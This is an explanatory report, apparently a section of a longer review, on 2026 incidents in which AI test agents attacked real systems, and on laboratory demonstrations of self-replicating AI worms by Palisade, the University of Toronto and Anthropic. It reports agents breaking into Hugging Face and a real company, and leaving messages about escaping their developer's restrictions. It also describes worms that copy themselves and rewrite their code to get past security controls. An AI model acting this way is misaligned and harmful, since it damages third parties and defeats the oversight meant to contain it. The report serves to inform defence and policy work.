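Only six runs were involved, about one in 23,500, and all were connected to one testing partner, Irregular, CyberScoop reported. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional computer system. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. In one incident, according to Government Technology, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and got into a database.

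The people who set up the exercise had left a way out of the environment open, so Claude did not have to break out as OpenAI's agents had. It applied its instructions to the wrong target. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake at Irregular involving its own agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*. Two developers had the same problem with the same partner, which suggests that a test's set-up matters at least as much as the model.

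Google has made a disclosure too, in which its Gemini models reached the systems of three companies.

The Australian case is less clear. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI has not published the details. In September, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that agents had tried to exploit weaknesses at three providers of public data, including an Australian health statistics body. It linked part of the activity it studied to agents that researchers had earlier attributed to OpenAI. Exame reported that Transluce saw no attempt succeed, but Transluce relied on incomplete public records. California has had information directly from OpenAI, so it may know of a success that Transluce could not see, or the two may be describing different events.

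### Swarms and worms

When Schneier posted Hugging Face's timeline in August, he asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". He was asking why nobody had prosecuted OpenAI, and the comparison is fair as a point about responsibility. Technically, the two are very different because the Morris worm copied itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together as a swarm, and OpenAI had started all of them.

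The number of agents in the attack grew because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of these found the message board and joined in, rather than because agents reproduced on the machines they took over. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues thought the attack's lack of useful results contributed to the drop. If the agents had been a worm, the copies on Hugging Face's machines would have kept going whether or not OpenAI's runs had ended.

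The agents left a program of their own on Hugging Face's servers to collect orders, carry them out and send back the results. This is the most important of several details in the published accounts that sound like self-copying. OpenAI describes the program as a small control script that an agent put there, and does not report that it contained a model or looked for new machines by itself. The script relied on agents for new orders.

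Hugging Face also wrote that the intruders used "self-migrating command-and-control" on public services. Command-and-control is the channel an intruder uses to send orders to machines they have already broken into. "Self-migrating" probably means that the agents moved this channel from one public service to another without human help. Moving the channel makes it harder to block but does not create another agent.

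The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that state attorneys general raised the alarm about messages an agent had left for its own future versions, some of them about getting free of OpenAI's restrictions. Such messages can be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. Knowledge passed from one group of agents to the other, but OpenAI had started both groups.

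The closest case to self-spreading happened inside OpenAI's own network. An agent put doctored software into an internal store under the name of a trusted piece of software, so that other machines might fetch and run it. The agent was trying to tamper with the target in its own test. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine had run the software.

None of this amounts to an agent copying itself onto a victim's machine. OpenAI's chronology of the attack lists stolen credentials, private data and code, and programs for controlling servers, but no working copy of a model installed at Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported no such copy when it described cleaning and rebuilding its servers, and Wijk and colleagues do not list copying among their main findings. In the Amap case, the agents did not communicate, as far as anyone could see. The published details of Anthropic's three incidents describe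 models gaining access and reading data.

### Applying the four questions

The Hugging Face case gives a mixed answer on whether there was software made to do harm. OpenAI built the agents to take a test, and nobody there intended an attack. But the control script existed only to run commands on servers whose owner had not agreed to it, so it fits the definition of malware even though an AI agent deployed it. The script and the agents therefore need separate answers:

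| Software | Made to do harm? | Copied itself? | AI model chose its steps while it ran? | Outside a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| The script they left there | Yes | None reported | No, it carried out orders | Yes |
| The agents that queried Amap | No | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Anthropic's three incidents | No | None reported | Yes | Yes |

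The Hugging Face attack had three of the four features of an AI worm, divided between the agents and their script. It lacked the fourth, self-copying.

The agents had little reason to copy themselves. OpenAI was already supplying their computing power and launching more of them. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI ran, and a copy on a Hugging Face server would not have helped them do so. The absence of copying in July is therefore weak evidence about whether such agents could copy themselves if someone gave them that goal.

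## Two laboratory demonstrations of AI worms, May and June 2026

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two research teams had set up test machines and given AI agents the goal of copying themselves. Palisade Research, a group in Berkeley, California, that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, published its experiment on 7 May. Nicolas Papernot's team at the University of Toronto, with colleagues from the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, followed on 2 June, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. In both experiments, agents broke into some of those machines and started copies of themselves there, and the copies attacked further machines.

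### Palisade's experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could, without help, break into a target computer and get a working copy of a model running on it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* that earlier studies had usually given the agent a login for the other machine. Palisade told its agents which machine to attack, but they had to find the weakness themselves. It also told them to make copies of themselves, so the experiment measured whether models can spread, not whether they would do so unprompted.

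The team tested Claude, GPT and Qwen models. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude and GPT agents can't reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so these agents installed a Qwen model instead. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate |
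|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The 19 per cent rate for the larger Qwen model applies to its first target. When the researchers set its copies against other targets, the rate fell to 9 per cent and then 6 per cent, so the paper gives a range of 6–19 per cent.

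In the attacks behind the 81 per cent figure, Claude installed software that ran on Qwen, not a copy of itself. If that software had attacked another machine, it would presumably have succeeded about as often as Qwen does.

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops to 15 per cent and the larger Qwen model's to 7 per cent. But refusals give little protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train it not to refuse. The samples are also small. With 12 successes in 36 runs, GPT-5.4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, so its tie with the smaller Qwen model is weak evidence that their true rates are equal. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, whose rates are probably higher.

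The researchers also gave the smaller Qwen model a single instruction on a machine in Canada and let it spread without intervening. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the third copy.

### How soft were the targets?

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, criticized Palisade's test environments, telling the Guardian they were "like soft jelly in many cases", as Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the work valuable and probably the first of its kind, but expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

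Air and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their paper. They gave each target one easily exploited weakness and no defences, stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and told the agents which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle for a real AI worm would be finding machines that are both poorly protected and powerful enough to run the model, which they did not test.

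Their detailed results also support O'Reilly. Opus 4, a model from May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent therefore came almost entirely from models getting better at installing and running the copy, and is little evidence that they got better at breaking in.

O'Reilly also pointed out that the copying would be easy to notice. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and O'Reilly compared sending that much data through a company's network at every step to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain.

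Nobody at Palisade seems to have answered O'Reilly by name, but the paper discusses detection. Organisations that run AI models routinely move large model files, so one more transfer may not stand out. Making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the typical organisation takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that the paper cites. That figure covers all intruders, including quiet ones, so it probably overstates how long a noisy worm would go unnoticed. Still, most machines that could run a stolen copy are in organisations like these. The transfer would be much easier to spot in an ordinary office, but few office computers could run the model.

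Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that millions of the world's billions of computers are suitable, so a worm would have to search for them, but the search would not necessarily be very hard. Ladish was responding to people who are reassured by the shortage of suitable machines.

Palisade also built a public simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, with the number of copies doubling about every 53 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and that the researchers call the result an upper limit. The simulator also appears to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment ran on Qwen.

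Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term worry than a model roaming the internet. CERT-In's account of the campaign against Indian companies five months later fits that forecast.

### The Toronto worm

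Palisade's agents attacked one named machine at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm into a simulated company network of 33 machines and let it find its own targets. The network included servers, office computers and devices such as cameras and printers. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing.

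The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting from one machine and without intervening. On average, the worm:

- correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, counting one for each machine;
- gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines;
- started working copies on 20.4 machines.

The copies made further copies, over about five generations on average and as many as seven in two of the runs.

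Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network and replicated to 61.8 per cent of it. The second figure is correct, since the worm replicated to 20.4 of the 33 machines. But it exploited 23.1 machines, which is only 70 per cent of 33. The 73.8 per cent figure comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. Their wording clearly refers to the whole network, so this looks like a slip, and 70 per cent is the right figure. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported the higher figure as "nearly three-quarters" of the machines.

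Single attempts failed more often than these averages suggest. Attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and most failures came from mistakes the model made in writing code. In *Import AI 467* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied the rates for the three stages and estimated that about 37 per cent of attempts went all the way from finding a weakness to starting a copy. The worm did better over a week because its copies kept retrying machines that had resisted, and a language model doesn't do exactly the same thing each time.

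The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because it queried its model hundreds of times for each target, whereas WannaCry repeated a prepared attack. The number of infected machines rose at a steady rate at first rather than exponentially, then levelled off as only the difficult machines remained. The copies in each run shared a limited supply of computing power, which may partly explain this.

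The network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and none had antivirus or other active defences. The researchers had also written software to handle much of the copying, because the model made too many errors doing it unaided. The results therefore show how well the worm could exploit weak machines, but not how well it could find a few weak ones among many strong ones or survive once defenders noticed it.

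Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's three incidents, similarly told the New York Times that there is usually a large gap between what works in a laboratory and what does serious damage outside it. Lahav called AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and said their odd behaviour can set off alarms. The New York Times report appears in The Star as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

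### Fixed and generated attack logic

Guan and colleagues argue that their worm belongs to a new class because of how it chooses its attacks. An ordinary worm uses what they call "encoded logic". Even if it carries several attack methods, they are fixed, so defenders can patch every flaw it exploits.

An AI worm can instead use "generated logic", working out an approach for each machine and revising that approach if it fails. Defenders who capture a copy may therefore not learn what the worm will try next.

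Suppose ten of an office's thirty computers run an outdated program, another ten have weak passwords, and the other ten give ordinary users too much access. A conventional worm that exploits the outdated program can infect only the first ten, and patching the program stops it. A worm that generates its attacks could in principle infect all thirty, and after the patch it could still infect twenty.

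The experiment supports this argument fairly well. The 33 machines had many different weaknesses, and the same worm handled most of them. Three had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took full control of these three machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 per cent, using published information that the researchers had made available to it. An AI worm could therefore exploit new flaws without anyone retraining its model, as long as somebody publishes the details and its copies can get them.

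Guan and colleagues explain on their project's web page that the worm targeted publicly known but unpatched flaws and configuration errors, which also account for most real attacks. It did not discover any previously unknown flaws. Patching and correcting configurations would therefore still work, but defenders would have to do both much more thoroughly.

Papernot rightly told the New York Times that there is "no longer a single software fix" for such a worm. Papernot's other claim, that defending against it would take "a perfectly secure system", is too strong. Even in an undefended network where every machine was vulnerable, the worm failed to take control of about ten of the 33 machines in a week. An organisation would need to make its machines too hard for the worm's particular model to break into, although that standard will rise as models improve.

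### Running on captured machines

The other central claim is that no AI company could switch the worm off, because it uses an open-weight model. If the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it can run the model there, and copies on weaker machines, such as cameras, can send their prompts to that machine. The attacker pays nothing for the extra computing power, and as long as several captured machines can run the model, losing one won't stop the others.

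This depends on how many suitable machines the worm can reach. The model needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory. But in a network without such a GPU, the copies would have to query an outside machine, and the network's owner could block that connection.

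In the main experiment, every copy of the worm sent its queries to a model on shared servers, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs. The experiment therefore did not test whether the worm could run its model on captured machines. The researchers tested this separately by giving the worm administrator access to a machine with a GPU and checking whether it could start the model and a copy of itself. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent).

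The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power therefore rests on two experiments that the authors ran separately. Palisade's chain supplies some of the missing evidence, because each copy ran on the machine it had just entered. But Palisade had chosen those machines and made sure they were powerful enough. Neither team showed a worm that searches a network by itself and also runs on whatever hardware it finds there. The separate results make such a worm plausible, and neither paper suggests that the abilities can't be combined.

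O'Reilly told Goldman that worms with local models would have to move large files, which security teams could detect, and that this advantage for defenders would shrink as models get smaller. The objection also applies to the Toronto worm, but less strongly, because only the machines that run the model need the large file.

### What the researchers contained and withheld

The Toronto team never released the worm outside its laboratory. The worm ran inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on a network with no connection to the internet. The researchers put all their safety controls outside those virtual machines, because a worm with full control of a machine can disable any safeguard on it. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get past local security controls.

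The team used four layers of protection and monitored them continuously. Traffic filters blocked outgoing connections, a store of saved files stood in for the internet, and further controls isolated the laboratory's servers. The worm could start only after a cryptographic check confirmed that it was inside the test environment.

Guan and colleagues did not give the worm any means of hiding, and their published paper omits the name of the model, much of the worm's design and some experimental details. They are keeping the code private while the university sets up a way for vetted researchers to request access. Before publishing, they consulted the university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat.

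Withholding these details makes the work harder to misuse, but it also means outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment or find out how much of the worm's success came from the unnamed model and how much from the software around it. The authors attribute most of it to the software. Earlier evaluations had found small open-weight models too weak for this kind of attack, but the authors think those evaluations underestimated the models by testing them with simpler software. If they are right, a safety test of a model by itself can miss what a skilled developer could do with it.

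### The defences they propose

The authors recommend three kinds of technical defence:

- **Detection.** The prototype left regular traces in network traffic and on the machines it entered, and monitoring software could look for these. But an attacker could tell a later worm to hide them.
- **Fewer weaknesses.** Organisations can use AI to search their own systems for the flaws a worm would find. They also need to test and install patches faster, since a worm could start using a newly published flaw within hours.
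- **Barriers inside the network.** Splitting a network into sections limits how many machines an intruder can reach from any one of them. Checking every request for access, even from a machine already inside, makes it harder to move around. Removing unneeded software gives the worm less to attack.

Barriers look like the most useful defence against this kind of worm, because they can work even when nobody knows which flaw it will use next. Guan and colleagues say that even basic divisions would have limited their worm's reach substantially. They are probably right, but they did not test barriers or any other active defence. They plan to publish the test network, which would let other researchers test the claim.

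The worm's slowness would also give defenders days to respond, instead of the few hours they had in the Indian campaign. Faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

Guan and colleagues want independent experts to review the containment plans of researchers who build such worms, separately from the science. They also call for common rules on which details to withhold and who may see them. They point out to governments that rules for AI companies alone would leave much of the problem unaddressed, because no single company controls the model, the hardware and the software around it.

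### The four questions for the laboratory worms

Both teams built their software to break only into computers they controlled, and neither intended it to do harm. If someone released the Toronto worm on other people's networks, it would become malware without any change to its code.

The Toronto worm and Palisade's Qwen agents copied themselves, and the Qwen agents' copies ran on the new machines and could continue from there. The Claude and GPT agents did not copy themselves, because they installed a different model. In every case, an AI model chose the steps while the software ran, though in Toronto the researchers' own programs did much of the copying. Both experiments count as laboratory experiments here because the experimenters controlled every machine.

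The answers are therefore no, yes, yes and no for the Toronto worm and the Qwen agents, compared with no, no, yes and yes for the test agents that reached Indian companies.

Palisade's chain ended on a server in India that the researchers had obtained from a cloud provider and made vulnerable for the experiment. An AI program broke into the server and started a copy of itself there, and the researchers ended the run once the copy was working. This happened months before the New Indian Express wrote of self-propagating AI malware "in India and abroad".

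## Anthropic's October 2026 study of AI worms on household devices

The AI worms in the May and June demonstrations depended on data-centre GPUs, which few homes or ordinary offices have. On 12 October 2026, ten days before the New Indian Express column appeared, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which tested whether a worm could run on much cheaper hardware. They concluded that small models may be only months from being able to spread by themselves across smart ovens, television boxes and other household devices. The column took the term "AI worms" from their study.

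William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, studied what they call a weight-based replicator. This kind of worm carries its model's weights or downloads them again from a public site, so it doesn't depend on a central server that somebody could shut down.

Zhou and Freeman tested three of the abilities a complete worm would need, separately and with different models, but did not build one. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic as seeing "signs of life for AI worms" but not yet "a full rogue replicator".

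### Fifteen television boxes

The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which play streaming video on a television, for about $55 each. They wanted to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, on them. Even with each parameter stored in half a byte, the model takes up 13 gigabytes, but each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory.

They therefore split the model across the boxes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Each box held two layers and passed its results to the next, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

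Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a hundred-word answer would take around six minutes. An agent has to process far more text than that to get anything done, because it writes out its reasoning and commands and then reads the results.

The test showed that very cheap devices can run a fairly capable model. The researchers owned the boxes and distributed the model themselves, so the test did not involve self-propagation. Conditions were also favourable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that 4 gigabytes is a lot of memory for such a box and that the boxes exchanged data over a fast local network. Hijacked boxes would mostly be in different homes, so each exchange would take longer.

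### Nine kinds of hardware

To run its model on an unfamiliar device, a worm must identify the chip, find software that works with it and deal with any errors.

Zhou and Freeman asked Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The nine included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, a PC with a gaming graphics card, and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD that are normally used in data centres. This is a good result for adaptability in general, but because the test included such different hardware, it does not give a success rate for ovens and TV boxes.

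The model also did better with notes from earlier attempts. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that its success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, as each instance read what its predecessors had written. Without notes, the model failed in more than half of its attempts. A worm could easily use this method, because notes are small text files and the model needs no retraining. If one copy worked out how to set itself up on a popular TV box, later copies could follow its notes on every box of the same type.

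### Eight emulated devices

The third test came closest to a worm. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud servers and released an agent among them. The agent had to move from one device to the next, transfer files and start a model on each. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

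The researchers deliberately left each device with a maintenance connection that required no login, so the agent never had to break in. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged, in a passage that La Nouvelle Tribune quotes, that this makes their result an upper limit on success in the real world. They did not test whether the agent could get past real security controls.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, not on the devices. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, enough to fill the memory of at least 250 of the TV boxes. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from Meta, on each device. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* says GLM-5.2 "copied itself" across the machines, but Tom's Hardware makes clear that it did not. Switching off the server would have ended the outbreak, so this test did not demonstrate a worm with no central off switch, which is what makes a weight-based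 replicator so worrying.

No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The researchers let the other models ask a larger one for help, but the models did not use this option effectively.

In the study, one open-weight model can manage the spreading but is far too big for the devices, and smaller models that fit on the devices can't yet do the whole job. As Zhou and Freeman describe it, the smallest model that can replicate reliably (the "floor") is still larger than the largest model the devices can run (the "ceiling").

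### Two million devices, forty chips

Zhou and Freeman based their estimate of how much computing power a worm could gather on the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, most of them cheap Android TV boxes. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. Zhou and Freeman equate this to roughly 40 Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips introduced in 2022.

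On these figures, one H100 does as much computing as 50,000 TV boxes. An attacker who only wanted computing power would do much better to rent 40 H100s than to hijack two million devices and keep them running. A worm on household devices would appeal to an attacker mainly because it costs nothing to run and is hard to remove, but it would have very little computing power for the number of devices it infected.

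Such a worm would also spread slowly. The researchers estimated that preparing a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with the small Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma, compared with seconds for WannaCry. They based these estimates on the speed of the boxes and the number of tokens that set-up required in their tests.

Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 "agent-years" at the fastest of these speeds. The elapsed time would be much shorter, because the agents would work at the same time and every new copy would add another. If each copy made one more every 28 hours, a single infected device would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Gemma is slower and needs 15 boxes for each copy, so two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies. At 150 hours a doubling, it would reach that number after 17 doublings, or about 15 weeks.

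Neither calculation accounts for failed attempts, time spent looking for targets, or owners who unplug their devices. These factors matter a great deal for a slow worm, because a copy has to survive long enough to make another. Suppose each box has a 1 per cent chance of going offline each day. A group of 15 would then have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting the 150 hours without losing a member. The worm could keep spare copies of each layer on other boxes, but each working model would then need more devices.

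Zhou and Freeman said the estimate of scale is rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Other devices would give a worm more power. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment, some of which have chips built to run small AI models.

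A worm also doesn't need a model on every device. It could use ordinary code for routine work and consult a model only when something unexpected happened. Tom's Hardware considers this hybrid a real concern. Most infections would then take seconds, and a few thousand devices, or a handful of captured servers, might supply all the reasoning. But defenders would have to find fewer machines to stop the worm from adapting. Another design that Anthropic discusses has a similar weakness. In it, the worm steals credentials for a commercial AI service and uses that service's model, which would free it from the hardware limits until the service noticed and cancelled the credentials.

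### Large files and quarantine

As O'Reilly said of the May experiment, moving a model's weights makes a worm conspicuous. Splitting the model adds constant traffic, because the boxes must pass results down the chain for every token. A worm that spreads faster makes more of this traffic, so it is easier to detect.

According to Tom's Hardware, the traffic would make such a worm very easy to detect. That is probably true in a well-run company, but less so in a home. A streaming box downloads gigabytes on an ordinary evening, and few households monitor what their devices do. If the box fetched its model from a public site, the download might look much like a film. A TV box exchanging data all day with 14 others in strangers' homes would look more suspicious, and internet providers are well placed to notice it even when the owners aren't.

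After the Mirai worm took over cameras and routers in 2016, some internet providers notified infected customers and restricted their internet access to a short list of safe sites. This cleared 92 per cent of infections within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent where customers received no notice, according to NDTV. An AI worm could be harder to remove. Mirai stayed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it, but a worm that saved its model to storage could survive a restart.

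Zhou and Freeman also want manufacturers to ship devices with safer settings, and point to Britain, which has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Safer settings would help just as much against ordinary worms, but would do little about the insecure devices already in people's homes, especially those that no longer get updates because the maker has gone out of business.

### The forecast

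Zhou and Freeman expect small models, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer, to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". Some news reports left out this delay. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, for example, says small models will replicate autonomously by the end of the year, but the researchers expect them to have only the necessary ability by then.

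The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single measure of general ability. Zhou and Freeman extended the trend for small models to estimate when it would reach GLM-5.2's level.

This assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's score could also do what GLM-5.2 did on the eight Android devices, which may not be true. Developers can train a small model to do well on the kinds of questions used in tests, but it may still fail at a task with dozens of dependent steps. Zhou and Freeman found that small models make mistakes when combining steps. Running each new small model through the Android test would check the assumption directly.

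In Palisade Research's May experiment, however, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters completed the whole sequence in about a third of its runs. It ran on a data-centre GPU and had an easy target. Gemma is almost the same size, and the 15 boxes could run it. A model small enough for the devices may therefore already have much of the ability it needs, or may acquire it about when Anthropic expects.

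Speed is a longer-lasting obstacle. A model as capable as GLM-5.2 but the size of Gemma would still produce only 0.39 tokens a second on the same boxes. It would set up faster because it would waste fewer tokens on mistakes, but cutting the time from days to minutes would take much faster devices or much smaller models. The index does not measure either. Zhou and Freeman expect both in time, and they are probably right, but the end-of-2026 date applies only to the models' ability, not to the arrival of a fast worm.

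### How outside experts responded

Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models for laboratories, safety organisations and governments. Canal said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the forecast was "maybe a little earlier" than the summer of 2027, when Canal would have started to worry. That gap of about six months is small for this kind of prediction. Canal acknowledged that Anthropic's staff might know better, since they see research that outsiders don't, and attributed the recent pace of progress to laboratories using their own AI tools for research.

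Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai that Zhou and Freeman cite, also expects self-replicating models to arrive. But Bailey objects to describing what Anthropic tested as self-replication, because a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each new machine, and a device that holds two layers of a model can't do anything alone. Bailey thinks a real AI botnet would more likely put a small program on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

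That seems the more practical design, given how little a TV box can do. It would still be a worm if the small program copied itself to other devices without a person directing it, so Bailey's point is a stronger objection to Anthropic's description of how the worm would work than to the claim that it would be dangerous.

Bailey also doubts how new the threat is. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although people had to adapt it to each type of chip. AI could take over that work, which would "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without making new kinds of attack possible. Bailey doesn't think Anthropic convincingly showed even this, because the network was simulated and breaking in was trivial. This criticism is fair for the third test, but the second gives better evidence, since the Qwen model adapted to eight types of hardware without a person doing the work for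 each.

Bailey is less persuasive on worms that change their behaviour to avoid detection. According to Engadget, Bailey thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to do this, which Anthropic did not attempt. But the worm that Guan and colleagues built devised a different attack for each target, and sometimes rewrote its own code, without any retraining.

Varun Chandrasekaran, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois, found the results unsurprising and in line with other recent work. Chandrasekaran told AFP that the biggest threat now is people who use AI to improve their attacks, because that is already happening on a large scale. The two threats are connected, though, because the first person to release an AI worm may well be a criminal who wants a botnet. In that case it would not matter much whether models would ever spread without being told to.

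Safeguards built into the models are unlikely to prevent this. Canal said that almost any published method for removing them succeeded in EquiStamp's work with the research organisation FAR.AI. Bailey and Canal therefore both conclude that the main defence is ordinary security: installing updates, using good passwords and keeping vulnerable devices apart from the rest of a network.

Some people also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company filed to sell shares to the public two weeks after the post, and critics in the White House and Silicon Valley have accused it and OpenAI of stoking fear to bring in rules that would hold back smaller rivals. The study reflects badly on open-weight models, which other companies make and which Anthropic's customers could use instead of Claude. But Zhou and Freeman also published numbers that make the threat look distant, including the 40-chip comparison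 and the set-up times. Canal thought Anthropic was more likely motivated by worry about reckless competitors.

### The four questions for Anthropic's tests

The researchers built nothing meant to do harm. They used TV boxes they had bought and simulated devices, so the tests stayed in the laboratory. An AI model chose the steps in the hardware and Android tests, but not in the TV-box test, where people set everything up.

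Self-copying is the hardest to judge. In the Android test, the agent moved from device to device, so its program seems to have copied itself while relying on a model elsewhere, much as the Toronto worm relied on its shared servers. The model directing the agent stayed where it was, and there is no report that the smaller model the agent installed helped it spread. The answers for the Android test are therefore no, in part, yes and no.

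## Malware in circulation that comes closest to the description

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm an AI worm outside a laboratory, in India or anywhere else. Giuseppe Serio of the security company Upstream takes the threat seriously, but said in October, after Anthropic's study, that "we are not yet looking at a demonstrated real-world AI worm" (Tom's Guide, *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*).

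A large outbreak would probably have been detected, because researchers need to find only one of a worm's many copies. A small or failed attempt could easily have gone unnoticed. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, complained to AFP that outsiders learn only what AI developers choose to release, according to The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. He wants companies to be required to report security incidents. That would help outsiders learn about test agents that escape, but it would help less with criminals' attacks, because criminals don't report them.

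Several pieces of real malware do meet part of the description.

### CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults four AI models

Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, has built a tool called CAIRN to find malware with AI built in. CAIRN searches the data attached to files for traces such as instructions for a language model or the addresses of AI services, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). Talos has run it on malware going back to July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team reported LAMEHUG, the earliest known malware with AI built in.

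The first result Talos published from CAIRN is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It queries four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) about what to do next and follows the majority. The models choose from a fixed set of options, which are to steal data, insert code, or make sure the program stays on the machine, and don't include copying the program to another machine.

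Ordinary malware of this kind gets its commands from a server that the attacker controls, and defenders can find and block that server. CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't need such a server, but it needs working accounts with AI companies, and those companies can close the accounts.

The copy that Talos examined had only placeholders instead of the keys to those accounts. The researchers confirmed from the code that the voting would work, but never saw the program attack anyone. The code is good evidence that somebody has written malware for an AI model to steer, but it doesn't show that anybody has used it. The models can only choose among actions that the developer has already written, whereas the Toronto worm devised its own attacks.

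### Darktrace's claim about India in 2017

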